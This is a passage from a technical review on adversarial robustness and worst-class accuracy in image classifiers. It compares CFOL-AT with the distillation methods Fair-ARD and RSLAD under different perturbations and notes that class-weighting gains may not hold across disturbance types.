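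Nearly all the worst-class results also use the same perturbation limit, 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* raised the limit and found that CFOL-AT still helped the weakest classes, with slightly lower average accuracy. CFOL-AT uses no teacher, so the result may not carry over to distillation.

Zhao and colleagues' tests suggest that some gains depend on how the images are altered. Fair-ARD's worst-class accuracy is 4.5 points above RSLAD's with random noise but 1.5 points below it with altered colour channels. Class weights that help against one disturbance may therefore not help against another, and a student network meant for outdoor cameras would need tests with blur, poor light and bad weather as well as adversarial attacks.
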